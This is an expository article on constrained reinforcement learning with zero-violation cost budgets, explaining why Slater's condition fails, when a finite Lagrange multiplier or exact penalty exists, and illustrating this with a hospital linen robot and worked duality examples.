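# Zero-violation budgets in constrained reinforcement learning: what happens when Slater's condition fails

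## From a logical safety rule to a cost budget of zero

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, within a fixed budget. The cost may measure fuel, emissions, wear on a machine or breaches of a safety rule. A zero-violation budget is the strictest case, in which the agent may incur no cost at all. Translating a rule of the form "never do this" into a cost usually produces a budget of zero.

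Lagrangian methods, the usual way to solve such problems, subtract a weighted cost from the reward. Most of the theory behind them assumes that some behaviour keeps its cost strictly below the budget, an assumption known as Slater's condition. With a budget of zero and costs that are never negative, the assumption fails in every environment, because no behaviour can have a total cost below zero.

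The underlying model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule, possibly randomized, for picking actions. Its return, J_R(π), is its expected total reward.

### The robot and its automaton

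Consider a robot that carries linen to a hospital ward. It must never enter the ward before washing, and the washing station lies some way off. A back corridor leads to the station without going near the ward, and a robot that takes this safe route earns an expected return of 8. A shortcut past the ward door saves time and brings the expected return to 10, but in 1 run in 100 somebody jostles the robot through the door while it is still unwashed. (The numbers are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.)

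Whether a robot in the ward has broken the rule depends on whether it washed before entering, which its position alone does not show. A finite automaton can record this. It has a fixed number of states, reads events one at a time and moves between states accordingly. The robot's automaton has three states: "unwashed", where it starts, "washed" and "violated". From "unwashed", washing leads to "washed" and entering the ward leads to "violated"; other events leave the state unchanged. The automaton never leaves "washed", because one wash is enough here, or "violated", because washing afterwards does not undo the breach.

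Many rules fit this pattern. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) work with regular safety properties. A safety property is a rule for which every violation contains a "bad prefix", a finite initial history that no later behaviour can repair. The property is regular if a finite automaton can recognise all its bad prefixes. Every safety property written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", is regular. "The robot must eventually wash" is not a safety property, because no finite history rules out washing later.

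The product MDP combines the automaton with the environment. Each of its states pairs a location with an automaton state, such as (beside the ward door, unwashed). The location changes according to the environment's transition probabilities, and the automaton state changes according to the automaton's transition table. Actions and rewards are unchanged. A building with 50 locations gives at most 150 product states, and the current state contains everything the rule depends on. A policy based only on location must treat the washed and the unwashed robot alike at the ward door, so it either risks a breach or never delivers linen.

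The cost is then 1 on the transition into "violated" and 0 on every other transition. The automaton can make that transition at most once, so the total cost C of a run is 1 if the robot breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. Its expectation is

J_C(π) = E[C] = 1 · P(violation) + 0 · P(no violation) = P(violation).

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) proves this identity for any MDP with "error states", adding a terminal state so that a run that reaches an error incurs the cost exactly once. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) gets the same effect by splitting the unsafe region into an entry state with the cost and a sink with no cost. For the robot, J_C is 0 on the safe route and 0.01 on the shortcut.

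Whether J_C equals the probability of a violation depends on how the designer charges costs. If every step spent in "violated" costs 1, J_C is the expected time in violation. If the designer discounts, multiplying a cost at step t by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1, a late breach counts for less than an early one and J_C drops below the probability. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) counts every violating state, and allows larger costs for graver breaches, because a count gives the learner a finer signal than a yes or no. Under all these variants, an episode satisfies "always φ" exactly when its cumulative cost is zero, an equivalence stated in the same paper.

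### Why "never" means zero

A constrained MDP is an MDP with such a cost and a budget d. The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

With d = 0, the robot must always take the safe route, and the best achievable return is 8. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also builds its costs from automata and treats a strict constraint as a limit of zero violations.

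Even a small positive budget is a different rule from a budget of zero. With d = 0.001, the robot's best policy takes the shortcut in one run out of ten, which gives a return of 0.9 · 8 + 0.1 · 10 = 8.2 and a violation probability of exactly 0.001. It uses the whole budget because taking the shortcut more often raises the return. At a hundred deliveries a day, the constraint therefore permits about one unwashed entry every ten days. At d = 0.01, the robot takes the shortcut every time.

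Several authors object to budgets on expected cost for this reason. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023), a constraint on expected violation lets the agent occasionally enter unsafe states. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) likewise points out that some trajectories can break the rule while the average stays within its limit. In Goodall and Belardinelli's view, constrained MDPs are often inappropriate for highly safety-critical domains because these models enforce safety only in expectation.

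The objection mostly does not apply when the budget is exactly zero. The total cost is never negative, so its average J_C(π) can be zero only if the cost is zero with probability 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists "almost sure" constraints, which must hold with probability 1, as a separate and stricter kind of problem, but at a threshold of zero the same policies satisfy both formulations. The objection still applies to learning, because a constraint on the final policy does not prevent violations during training, and an algorithm may return a policy that violates the constraint.

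*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a budget of zero partly because a positive threshold is another setting to tune. The level of violation that learning needs in order to progress varies greatly between tasks, so the threshold becomes a setting of the algorithm as well as part of the problem statement. Geibel and Wysotzki instead ask the user for a tolerable risk between 0 and 1, because they hold that an agent in general cannot avoid error states completely. The disagreement is more about environments than values. A positive budget permits avoidable risk if a zero-risk policy exists, as in the robot's building, but a budget of zero has no solution if no such policy exists.

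### Prices, duality and Slater's condition

The Lagrangian turns the constraint into a price. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0 it is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

With d = 0, the Lagrangian is the return minus λ times the probability of violation. At λ = 50, the shortcut scores 10 − 50 · 0.01 = 9.5 and the safe route scores 8, so an agent maximising the Lagrangian still takes the shortcut.

The dual function records the best score at each price:

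g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

Computing g(λ) is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without constraints, in which the reward at each step is r − λc. The method is appealing in practice because any standard algorithm can solve this inner problem. Each value g(λ) is also an upper bound on the constrained optimum, P*. A policy within budget has J_C(π) − d ≤ 0, so subtracting λ times that number cannot lower its score, and g(λ), the maximum over all policies, is at least as high. The tightest bound is D*, the infimum of g over λ ≥ 0. Strong duality means that D* = P*, but it does not guarantee that some finite λ attains the infimum.

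Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the example of minimising x² subject to x ≥ 1, where the minimum value is 1. Adding the shortfall 1 − x to the objective with a multiplier λ gives x² + λ(1 − x), whose unconstrained minimum is λ − λ²/4, at x = λ/2. Because this is a minimisation problem, each of these values is a lower bound on the constrained minimum. The largest is 1, at λ = 2, so there is no duality gap and a finite multiplier attains the optimum.

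The constrained problem is equivalent, without further conditions, to maximising over π the minimum over λ of the Lagrangian. For a fixed policy within budget, that minimum is the return J_R(π), while for a policy over budget the Lagrangian falls to minus infinity as λ grows, so maximising over policies gives P*. Swapping the maximum and the minimum gives D*, which equals P* only when strong duality holds. Papers on safe reinforcement learning often move from the constraint to a multiplier without discussing this condition. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, presents minimising over λ the maximum over π as equivalent to the constrained problem.

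Algorithms usually search for the multiplier by dual ascent. After each policy update they measure the cost and set

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains the intuition: the penalty goes up while the policy exceeds its limit and comes down when there is slack. (The word "ascent" comes from minimisation problems, where the dual function is a lower bound to push upwards.)

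The rule works in Rawat's simulated factory, which can stay well below its carbon budget. The factory maximises profit under a budget of 31.35, which is 30 per cent of what its unconstrained optimum would emit, and an exact calculation gives an optimal multiplier of 1.20. In training, the multiplier rose from zero and settled near 1.40. Over ten training runs, emissions averaged 28.44, inside the budget, and the return was 178.4 against a constrained optimum of 186.4. The learned multiplier was somewhat too high and the policy somewhat too cautious, but the procedure clearly found the right region. The factory can shut down and emit nothing, which would put it 31.35 below its budget.

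Slater's condition requires exactly that kind of room. Some policy π′ must satisfy

J_C(π′) < d,

with a strict inequality. The safety margin ξ measures the room: it is d minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) contains a proof that strong duality holds whenever the rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds. As the discussion of assumptions in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) points out, the condition also yields a finite bound on the optimal multiplier. The bound takes one step. If π′ undercuts the budget by ξ, then at the optimal multiplier λ* its Lagrangian score is J_R(π′) + λ*ξ, and this cannot exceed D*. Hence

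λ* ≤ (D* − J_R(π′)) / ξ.

An algorithm designer can use such a bound to decide how large a multiplier the search must allow. The bound grows without limit as ξ approaches 0, and at ξ = 0 it gives no information.

### No policy costs less than nothing

If d = 0 and the cost is never negative, every run has a total cost C ≥ 0, so every policy has J_C(π) = E[C] ≥ 0. Slater's condition fails because it requires a policy with J_C(π) < 0.

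The argument does not depend on the building, the rewards, the probabilities or how the agent represents its policy, so a larger neural network or a better exploration scheme cannot restore the margin. It also holds for discounted costs and for costs that count every violating step. It does require that the cost never be negative. Suppose a designer instead measures safety with a signed quantity h, positive in unsafe states and negative in safe ones, and sets a budget of zero for its expected total. A policy that stays well clear of danger then has an expected total below zero, so a margin exists, but long safe stretches can also offset a short unsafe one. To forbid every violation, *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) replaces h with max{0, h}, which removes both the offset and the margin. In dual ascent, J_C(π) − d can then never be negative,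 so the multiplier can never decrease.

The sign of ξ distinguishes three cases. With d = 0.001, the robot's problem is feasible with a margin, because the safe route costs 0 and ξ = 0.001. With d = 0, the safe route still satisfies the rule, but its cost equals the budget, so there is no margin and ξ = 0. The problem with d = 0 would become infeasible if the robot's charging point were next to the ward door and, in 1 run in 1,000, a passer-by pushed the robot inside before it could act. Every policy would then have an expected cost of at least 0.001, so none would meet the budget, and ξ would be −0.001.

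The multiplier method breaks down when every policy exceeds its limit. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives a short proof that every update to the multiplier is then positive, which drives it to infinity. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) gives a test for infeasibility based on the automaton. If an event outside the agent's control can move the automaton into its violation state, no policy can enforce the specification as it stands. This test needs care with the original robot, because jostling is outside its control and leads to "violated", but the robot can stay away from the door where jostling happens. The test should therefore check whether some policy avoids every state in which the uncontrolled event could cause a violation.

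Sampled runs alone cannot show whether the lowest cost is zero or just very small. Belzner and Wirsing compute a Bayesian confidence that a policy obeys its rule with at least a required probability, starting from a uniform prior. If the required probability is 0.999, their formula gives 95 per cent confidence after roughly 3,000 runs without a violation. If it is 1, the confidence stays at zero no matter how many runs are free of violations. Knowing which transitions are possible can settle the question, and classical shields, which block dangerous actions, rely on this kind of knowledge.

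The robot's problem is therefore feasible, but no policy satisfies its constraint strictly, so Slater's condition fails. Strong duality can still hold, because Slater's condition is sufficient for it but not necessary. One example is minimising x subject to |x| ≤ 0. Like the robot's cost, |x| is never negative, so only x = 0 is feasible and no point satisfies the constraint strictly. With a multiplier of 1, the penalised objective x + |x| has a minimum of zero, which equals the constrained optimum. Strong duality therefore holds in this example, and a finite multiplier attains the dual optimum.

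## A finite problem in which a large enough penalty is exact

Every constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions has a finite optimal multiplier if some policy meets the budget, as does the problem of minimising x subject to |x| ≤ 0. This is because such an MDP is a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Strong duality for linear programs requires a feasible point but no safety margin.

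### The linear program

The return is a complicated function of the policy, because a different action in one state changes how often the robot visits all the others. As a function of the visits themselves it is linear. The occupancy measure q(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, and

J_R = Σ q(s, a) r(s, a),  J_C = Σ q(s, a) c(s, a),

where the sums run over all state-action pairs. Here c(s, a) is the expected cost of the step. For the robot, it is the probability that action a moves the automaton into "violated".

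The visits have to balance. For every state s,

Σ_a q(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) q(s′, a′).

The left side counts the visits to s. The right side adds the probability ρ(s) of starting there to the discounted visits that arrive from other states. According to *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), these equations are necessary and sufficient: any nonnegative q that satisfies them is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability q(s, a) divided by the total for s. (The robot's costs are undiscounted, but γ can equal 1 if every policy ends its run within a bounded expected number of steps.)

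The constrained problem is now to maximise Σ q r over all q ≥ 0 that satisfy the balance equations and Σ q c ≤ d. If the robot has 150 product states and four actions in each, the linear program has 600 unknowns, 150 equations and one budget inequality.

Every linear program has a companion minimisation problem, its dual. If the original has a feasible solution and its objective is bounded above, both problems attain their optimal values and the two values are equal. Both conditions hold here, because some policy meets the budget and the return is bounded. *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) applies the same theorem to a program with more elaborate constraints and states, "Linear programming duality does not depend on the Slater condition."

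The dual has one unknown V(s) for each balance equation and one unknown λ ≥ 0 for the budget. It minimises

Σ_s ρ(s) V(s) + λd

subject to V(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for all s and a.

For a fixed λ, the best V is the optimal value function of the unconstrained MDP with reward r − λc. Saldi (2018) carries out this step for cost-minimisation problems in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. With this V, the objective equals g(λ), so the dual of the linear program is the Lagrangian dual. The theorem guarantees that a finite multiplier attains the dual's minimum.

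The robot's choice between two routes is small enough to solve by hand. Let x be the share of runs on the safe route and y the share on the shortcut. The program maximises 8x + 10y subject to x + y = 1, 0.01y ≤ d and x, y ≥ 0. Its dual minimises v + λd subject to v ≥ 8, v ≥ 10 − 0.01λ and λ ≥ 0. When d = 0, λ = 200 attains the dual minimum of 8, which is the return of the safe route.

Plotting the best achievable return against the budget d helps explain what Slater's condition contributes in other problems. For the robot, this curve rises in a straight line from 8 at d = 0 to 10 at d = 0.01 and is flat from there on. An optimal multiplier at budget d is the slope of a line that touches the curve at d and never runs below it. The curve is always concave, because averaging the occupancy measures of two policies also averages their costs and returns. Slater's condition puts the budget in the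 interior of the range where the curve is defined, and a concave curve always has a touching line of finite slope there. A zero budget is at the left end of that range, where a concave curve can start out vertically, as √d does, and then no finite multiplier exists. This cannot happen in a finite problem, because the feasible set is a polytope with finitely many corners, so the curve consists of finitely many straight pieces, each with a finite slope.

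Papers on finite problems often assume Slater's condition anyway. For a model with finitely many states, a lemma in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) states that there is no duality gap and that the optimal multiplier is at most 2/(ξ(1 − γ)), where ξ is the safety margin. Only the bound requires the margin, and it equals 200,000 at γ = 0.99 and ξ = 0.001. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) also uses linear constraints on occupancy measures and derives strong duality from Slater's condition, but its objective is concave rather than linear, so the theorem for linear programs does not cover it directly. For Saldi's problems, which can have infinitely many states, the assumption supplies both the existence of an optimal multiplier and a bound on its size.

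### The threshold multiplier

With a budget of zero, a short calculation gives the smallest sufficient multiplier and proves strong duality again along the way. Let J* be the best return of any policy that never violates the rule. A violating policy π outscores the best safe one at multiplier λ if

J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) > J*, that is, if λ < (J_R(π) − J*) / J_C(π).

The ratio on the right is the extra return that π earns per unit of violation probability. The threshold multiplier is the largest such ratio:

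λ* = max of (J_R(π) − J*) / J_C(π) over deterministic policies π with J_C(π) > 0,

or zero if no violating policy earns more than J*. Randomized policies can be left out because the occupancy measure of a randomized policy is an average of those of deterministic policies, and averaging cannot push the ratio above its largest value. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. Each one in the formula has a positive cost, so λ* is the maximum of finitely many finite numbers. Above λ*, every policy that maximises the Lagrangian is safe and earns J*. The penalty is then exact: the penalised problem and the constrained problem have the same solutions.

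For the robot, λ* = (10 − 8)/0.01 = 200. At λ = 150 the shortcut scores 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, which is still higher than the other route's 8. The two routes tie at λ = 200, and at λ = 250 the shortcut scores lower, at 7.5.

The policy with the highest ratio of extra return to violation probability sets the threshold, and it need not be the most dangerous one. Suppose the robot could also cut through the ward's anteroom, with a return of 11 and a violation probability of 0.1. That route has a ratio of 3/0.1 = 30, so any multiplier large enough to rule out the shortcut also rules out the anteroom. For the same gain in return, a rarer violation needs a larger multiplier. If people jostled the robot in 1 run in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, with the returns unchanged, the threshold would rise to 20,000.

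The formula establishes that a threshold exists, but checking policies one by one is hopeless. With 150 states and four actions there are 4^150, or about 10^90, deterministic policies. A designer can replace the ratio with a cruder bound, as Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, do for rules in linear temporal logic. They build a product MDP from the environment and an automaton, and add to the return λ times a value V that measures how well the policy satisfies the rule. Their constraint asks for the highest achievable V, so it also makes sense if no policy satisfies the rule with certainty. They assume that every policy short of that maximum misses it by more than some gap ε > 0. Any multiplier above

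(R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

is then exact, where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest reward for a single step. The numerator, divided by 1 − γ, is the most that any policy could gain in return by breaking the rule, and ε is the least that it could lose in satisfaction.

The same reasoning for the robot uses the range of returns and the smallest positive violation probability. A designer who knows only that returns lie between 0 and 10, and that any route that can violate the rule does so with probability at least 0.01, would calculate a penalty of 10/0.01 = 1,000. This is safe but five times the true threshold. The gap assumption is also stricter than necessary, as Shah and colleagues say of their condition. They point out that a gap always exists among finitely many policies. Among randomized policies it disappears, because a robot that takes the shortcut with a tiny probability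 δ violates the rule with probability 0.01δ. Its extra return also shrinks, to 2δ, so the ratio of extra return to violation probability remains 200. In experiments, Shah and colleagues tune λ instead of relying on the bound, since ε is usually unknown.

### An unbounded ray of optimal multipliers

At a budget of zero the robot's dual function is

g(λ) = max{8, 10 − 0.01λ}.

The value of g falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 8 at λ = 200 and stays there, so every multiplier from 200 upward is optimal. This flat stretch appears in every feasible finite problem with a zero budget and nonnegative costs. Raising λ never raises a policy's score, so g never increases. Once g reaches its minimum, it stays there, and the optimal multipliers form an interval with no upper bound.

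A positive budget changes this, because the term λd now rewards the safe route for the part of the budget it leaves unused. The dual function becomes

g(λ) = max{8 + λd, 10 − λ(0.01 − d)}.

| Budget d | Multipliers that minimise g | Best achievable return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 and everything above | 8 |
| 0.001 | 200 only | 8.2 |
| 0.01 | everything from 0 to 200 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0 only | 10 |

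For any budget d strictly between 0 and 0.01, the constraint binds and 200 is the only optimal multiplier. At d = 0.01 the shortcut uses the entire budget, and for larger d the constraint is slack.

Slater's condition keeps the set of optimal multipliers bounded, and a finite problem loses this boundedness at a zero budget. At d = 0.001, the bound (D* − J_R(π′))/ξ gives (8.2 − 8)/0.001 = 200, which equals the true multiplier. A designer who does not know the optimum D* would have to use a larger value. With 10, the highest return of any policy, the bound becomes 2/0.001 = 2,000, and at d = 0.0001 it becomes 20,000, although the true multiplier is still 200.

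### Safe value functions

Engineers commonly subtract a large penalty from the reward when a system fails, and they usually choose the penalty by trial and error. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies when the resulting controller is both safe and optimal for the original, constrained task. The paper's penalty p plays the role of λ.

The systems are deterministic, so the current state and control input determine the next state. Some states count as failures, and a system that reaches one stops there. In other states, the system has not failed yet but can no longer avoid failing, as when a robot has rolled off a shelf and is in mid-air. The remaining states, from which some controller can avoid failure forever, form the viability kernel. The discounted risk of a run is γ^t if the system fails at step t and zero if it never fails, so a controller is safe if and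 only if this risk is zero.

The main theorem also assumes that, from any state outside the kernel, failure occurs within some fixed number of steps T, whatever the controller does. Massiani and colleagues then prove that there is a finite p* such that, for every p > p*, all optimal controllers of the penalised problem are safe and are optimal for the constrained problem. The same p* works for every starting state in the kernel. They call a value function with this property a safe value function.

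The proof compares the two sides of the kernel's border. Outside, the system can collect rewards for only a limited time before it pays a penalty worth at least pγ^T. If R is the largest reward available there, the value of any state outside the kernel is at most

R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − pγ^T.

Inside the kernel, a safe controller never incurs the penalty, so raising p does not lower the value of staying safe. A large enough p therefore makes even the best state outside worse than the worst state inside, by enough to outweigh the reward for the step that leaves the kernel, so leaving is never optimal.

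Solving for p brings in a factor of 1/γ^T. At γ = 0.9 this factor is about 2.9 for T = 10, about 194 for T = 50 and about 38,000 for T = 100. A short-sighted agent barely notices a failure that lies far ahead, so the penalty has to make up for the discounting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) arrives at the same dependence with a slightly different penalty. In its model, also deterministic, an unsafe state traps the system and yields a reward of −C at every step from then on, and any unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps. Comparing the best possible unsafe run with the worst possible safe one gives

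C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary reward.

Massiani and colleagues solve a continuous-time example in which a robot on a shelf receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while falling. Without a penalty, it would jump. Their general formula gives the exact penalty threshold for this example. With a shelf of length 1, a speed of 0.2 and a discounting time of 1, the threshold is about 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time and about 13.7 if it lasts 2. Making the agent more far-sighted lowers the threshold at first, but beyond a certain point the threshold rises again because the negative rewards on the shelf add up and make survival less attractive.

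The second example is a simplified satellite with a thruster that pushes it towards or away from the planet. It fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. Massiani and colleagues divide its positions and speeds into a grid of 401 by 301 cells and compute the value functions by brute force with γ = 0.6. The size of the required penalty depends heavily on how they write the reward:

- A reward of 1 for resting at the target orbit and 0 everywhere else needs no particular penalty. Any positive number works, because no doomed state ever pays anything.
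- A reward of 1 for being near the target distance, at whatever speed, requires a penalty of 111. A satellite that races through the target zone towards a crash collects the reward too.
- A reward of −1 for high speed, together with a charge for using the thruster, requires a penalty of at least 136. Staying in orbit now costs something, and a crash puts an end to the charges.

With rewards of about 1, the penalty must therefore exceed 100. This is partly because the discount factor is low. At γ = 0.6, each step of delay before failure multiplies the factor 1/γ^T by 1.67, and ten steps multiply it by about 165. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, penalising the earlier one is better.

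They say penalties work so well here because the zero-risk problem is hardly a constrained problem. With a limit of zero, every run must stay inside the viability kernel. Once the kernel is known, one can delete every action that leaves it and solve an unconstrained MDP with the remaining actions. Some deterministic controller is therefore optimal, and it is optimal from every starting state in the kernel. Neither property holds for constrained MDPs in general.

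### Why a positive budget has no exact penalty

The robot with a budget of 0.001 should take the shortcut in one run out of ten. At λ = 200 that policy maximises the Lagrangian, but so does every other mixture of the two routes, including always taking the shortcut, which exceeds the budget tenfold. Below 200 only the shortcut is optimal, and above 200 only the safe route is, so no multiplier makes the right mixture the only optimal policy.

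Massiani and colleagues give an even smaller example. A system can stay where it is, which earns nothing, or fail on purpose, which earns 1 immediately and incurs the risk cost one step later. With γ = 0.1, the discounted cost of any policy is a tenth of its return, so a risk budget of 0.01 limits the return to 0.1. With penalty p, the penalised objective is the return times (1 − 0.1p), which is zero for every policy at p = 10. Never failing, failing at once with certainty and the correct mixture are then all optimal, although certain failure has a cost of 0.1, ten times the budget. Strong duality holds in this example, but it guarantees only that the correct policy is among the optima of the penalised problem.

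At a zero budget, every optimal policy is safe once the penalty exceeds the threshold, and Massiani and colleagues rightly describe their result as stronger than strong duality. The lack of a margin helps here. The optimal multipliers form a ray, and in its interior no violating policy ties with the safe optimum. When a positive budget binds, the only optimal multiplier is the one at which such a tie occurs. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by part of the same group, restates the result in optimisation terms, calling the discounted risk an exact penalty function. It also proves that adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the choice of actions, destroys this exactness.

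### What the theorem leaves open

A finite deterministic system always satisfies the assumption of a bounded time to failure, but a smooth continuous one may not, because it can take arbitrarily long to fail near the border of the kernel. Massiani and colleagues reply that smooth models are often unrealistic at the border. In one model of landing honeybees, for instance, touchdown takes infinitely long, but real bees land because they stretch out their legs before they reach the surface.

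Massiani and colleagues' theorem does not cover random transitions such as the jostling at the ward door. They expect it to extend to noisy systems, using a smaller kernel from which a controller can avoid failure whatever the noise does. In a finite MDP, the threshold formula already covers random transitions, since it needs only each policy's return and violation probability. If the smaller kernel is empty, so that no policy is free of risk, they expect a penalty to harm optimality and recommend a positive risk budget instead.

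Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) do treat random transitions in *ROSARL*, for tasks that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state. They aim for the lowest achievable probability of an unsafe ending, which may be above zero. Their penalty is the range of the step rewards multiplied by D/C. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends. The controllability C is the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the probability of a safe ending. For the robot's two routes this difference is 0.01, so dividing by it multiplies the penalty by 100. Rare violations have the same effect in the threshold formula.

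Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested how the size of the penalty affects learning. They tried penalties between 0 and 5 in a small grid with a lava square, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties produced agents that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. Learning can slow down when the multiplier is very large even though all multipliers strictly above the threshold have the same optimal policies. Massiani and colleagues also prefer the smallest sufficient penalty, because a very large one can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned.

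The most serious gap is that the theorem does not cover neural networks. Its proof relies on the value of states inside the kernel being independent of the value of states outside it. A network uses the same weights for both, so learning large negative values outside the kernel can distort the values inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety and optimality for neural network controllers. Nearly all large applications use such controllers, so in practice the theorem is mainly a guide to design.

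### Long-run averages

Some tasks never end, and their natural objective is the average reward per step. The occupancy measure then records the long-run share of steps that the agent spends on each state-action pair, and the achievable shares no longer always form a polytope. Even so, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) prove in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* that, for a broad class of these problems, there is no duality gap and a finite multiplier attains the dual minimum. Their result assumes only that the problem is feasible, has finitely many states and actions, and is weakly communicating, which means that the agent can travel between any two states under some policy, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy.

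Suppose an agent has two rooms to use. Each step spent in room A earns 1 and costs 1, each step spent in room B earns nothing and costs nothing, and each move between the rooms earns nothing and costs 1. With an average cost budget of one half, the ideal would be to divide time equally between the rooms without ever moving. A stationary policy, which uses the same action probabilities at every visit to a state, cannot do this, because it must keep moving if it keeps using both rooms. It can make the moves as rare as it likes, so its average reward can come arbitrarily close to one half but never reach it. The constrained problem therefore has an optimal value but no optimal stationary policy. It also has an optimal multiplier, λ = 1, at which the dual function equals one half.

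The proof by Yu and colleagues compares the achievable shares with the polytope of all shares that satisfy the balance equations. Every point in the polytope is achievable except some on its boundary. The best value under the constraint is the same for both sets because the whole interior is achievable. The dual function is also the same, since every corner is achievable and a linear objective always has an optimum at a corner. Duality for the linear program over the polytope therefore also holds for the achievable shares. Yu and colleagues state that the theorem does not require Slater's condition. They assume a margin ξ only for their learning algorithm, where it gives λ* ≤ 1/ξ and lets them cap the multiplier at 2/ξ.

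The theorem covers a budget of zero, but a zero budget is a weaker requirement here. A finite number of violations does not change a long-run average, so a policy may break the rule a few times and still have an average cost of zero. The theorem does not cover the linen robot's automaton, because the automaton can end up in either "washed" or "violated" and leaves neither. If staff returned it to "unwashed" after every delivery and every breach, the states could become connected again. Without such a reset the problem is multichain, meaning that the agent can settle in separate parts of the state space. Yu and colleagues leave open whether strong duality over stationary policies holds in that case.

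## Problems in which no finite multiplier is enough

In a finite problem, the threshold multiplier is the largest of finitely many ratios of extra return to violation probability. If the agent chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as speeds or steering angles, there are infinitely many ratios, and they can grow without limit. If they do, some violating policy outscores the best safe one at every finite multiplier. This can happen even when strong duality holds.

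### A robot that chooses its speed

Suppose the linen robot always passes the ward door but can choose its speed v there, from 0 for the slowest crawl to 1 for full speed. Its expected return, again with hypothetical numbers, is 8 + 2v, and it breaks the rule with probability v². At the slowest crawl nobody can jostle it through the door, so the zero-budget problem is feasible, with an optimum of 8.

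Under a budget d between 0 and 1, the robot can go no faster than √d, so its best return is 8 + 2√d. Choosing the speed at random does not help, because for a given average speed any variation raises the average of v². The best return rises with d at a rate of 1/√d, which is 10 at d = 0.01 and 100 at d = 0.0001. The rate is infinite at d = 0, so no finite multiplier is optimal there.

The dual function leads to the same conclusion. At d = 0 the Lagrangian is 8 + 2v − λv². For λ ≥ 1 the best speed is v = 1/λ, which gives

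g(λ) = 8 + 1/λ and P(violation) = 1/λ².

At λ = 10 the robot breaks the rule in 1 run in 100, and at λ = 100 in 1 run in 10,000. As λ grows, g(λ) approaches 8, the constrained optimum, so there is no duality gap. But at every finite λ, g(λ) is above 8 and the robot goes slightly too fast. Its extra return per unit of violation probability is 2v/v² = 2/v, which exceeds λ whenever v is between 0 and 2/λ, so all speeds in that range outscore the safe crawl.

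TTIC's *Lecture 5* (2026), from a convex optimization course at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, shows the same structure in its simplest form with the problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 is feasible, so the optimum is 0. The dual function is −1/(4λ), which approaches 0 from below as λ grows but never reaches it. The lecture distinguishes whether some feasible point attains the optimum, whether the dual value equals the optimum, and whether some multiplier attains the dual value. This example has the first two properties but not the third.

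If the objective is x² instead of x, with the same constraint, every λ ≥ 0 is optimal. Slater's condition fails in both versions, so its failure alone does not determine whether a finite multiplier exists. That depends on how fast the reward and the cost change near the safe policy. As v approaches 0, the robot's extra return shrinks in proportion to v and its risk in proportion to v², so the risk vanishes faster. If the extra return were 2v², the threshold for the multiplier would be 2.

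A designer can also change the cost function. If the cost is the robot's speed, v, instead of its violation probability, v², the zero-budget problem stays the same, because both costs are zero only at v = 0. The Lagrangian becomes 8 + 2v − λv, and maximizing it with any multiplier λ above 2 gives the exact solution, v = 0. To make this change, the designer must know in advance that speed causes the violations.

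Real controllers often have finitely many settings, which makes the problem finite again. A finite multiplier then exists, but its size reflects the resolution of the speed control, not the ward. If the robot can set its speed only in steps of 0.01, the slowest risky speed is 0.01 and the threshold is 2/0.01 = 200. With steps of 0.001, the threshold is 2,000.

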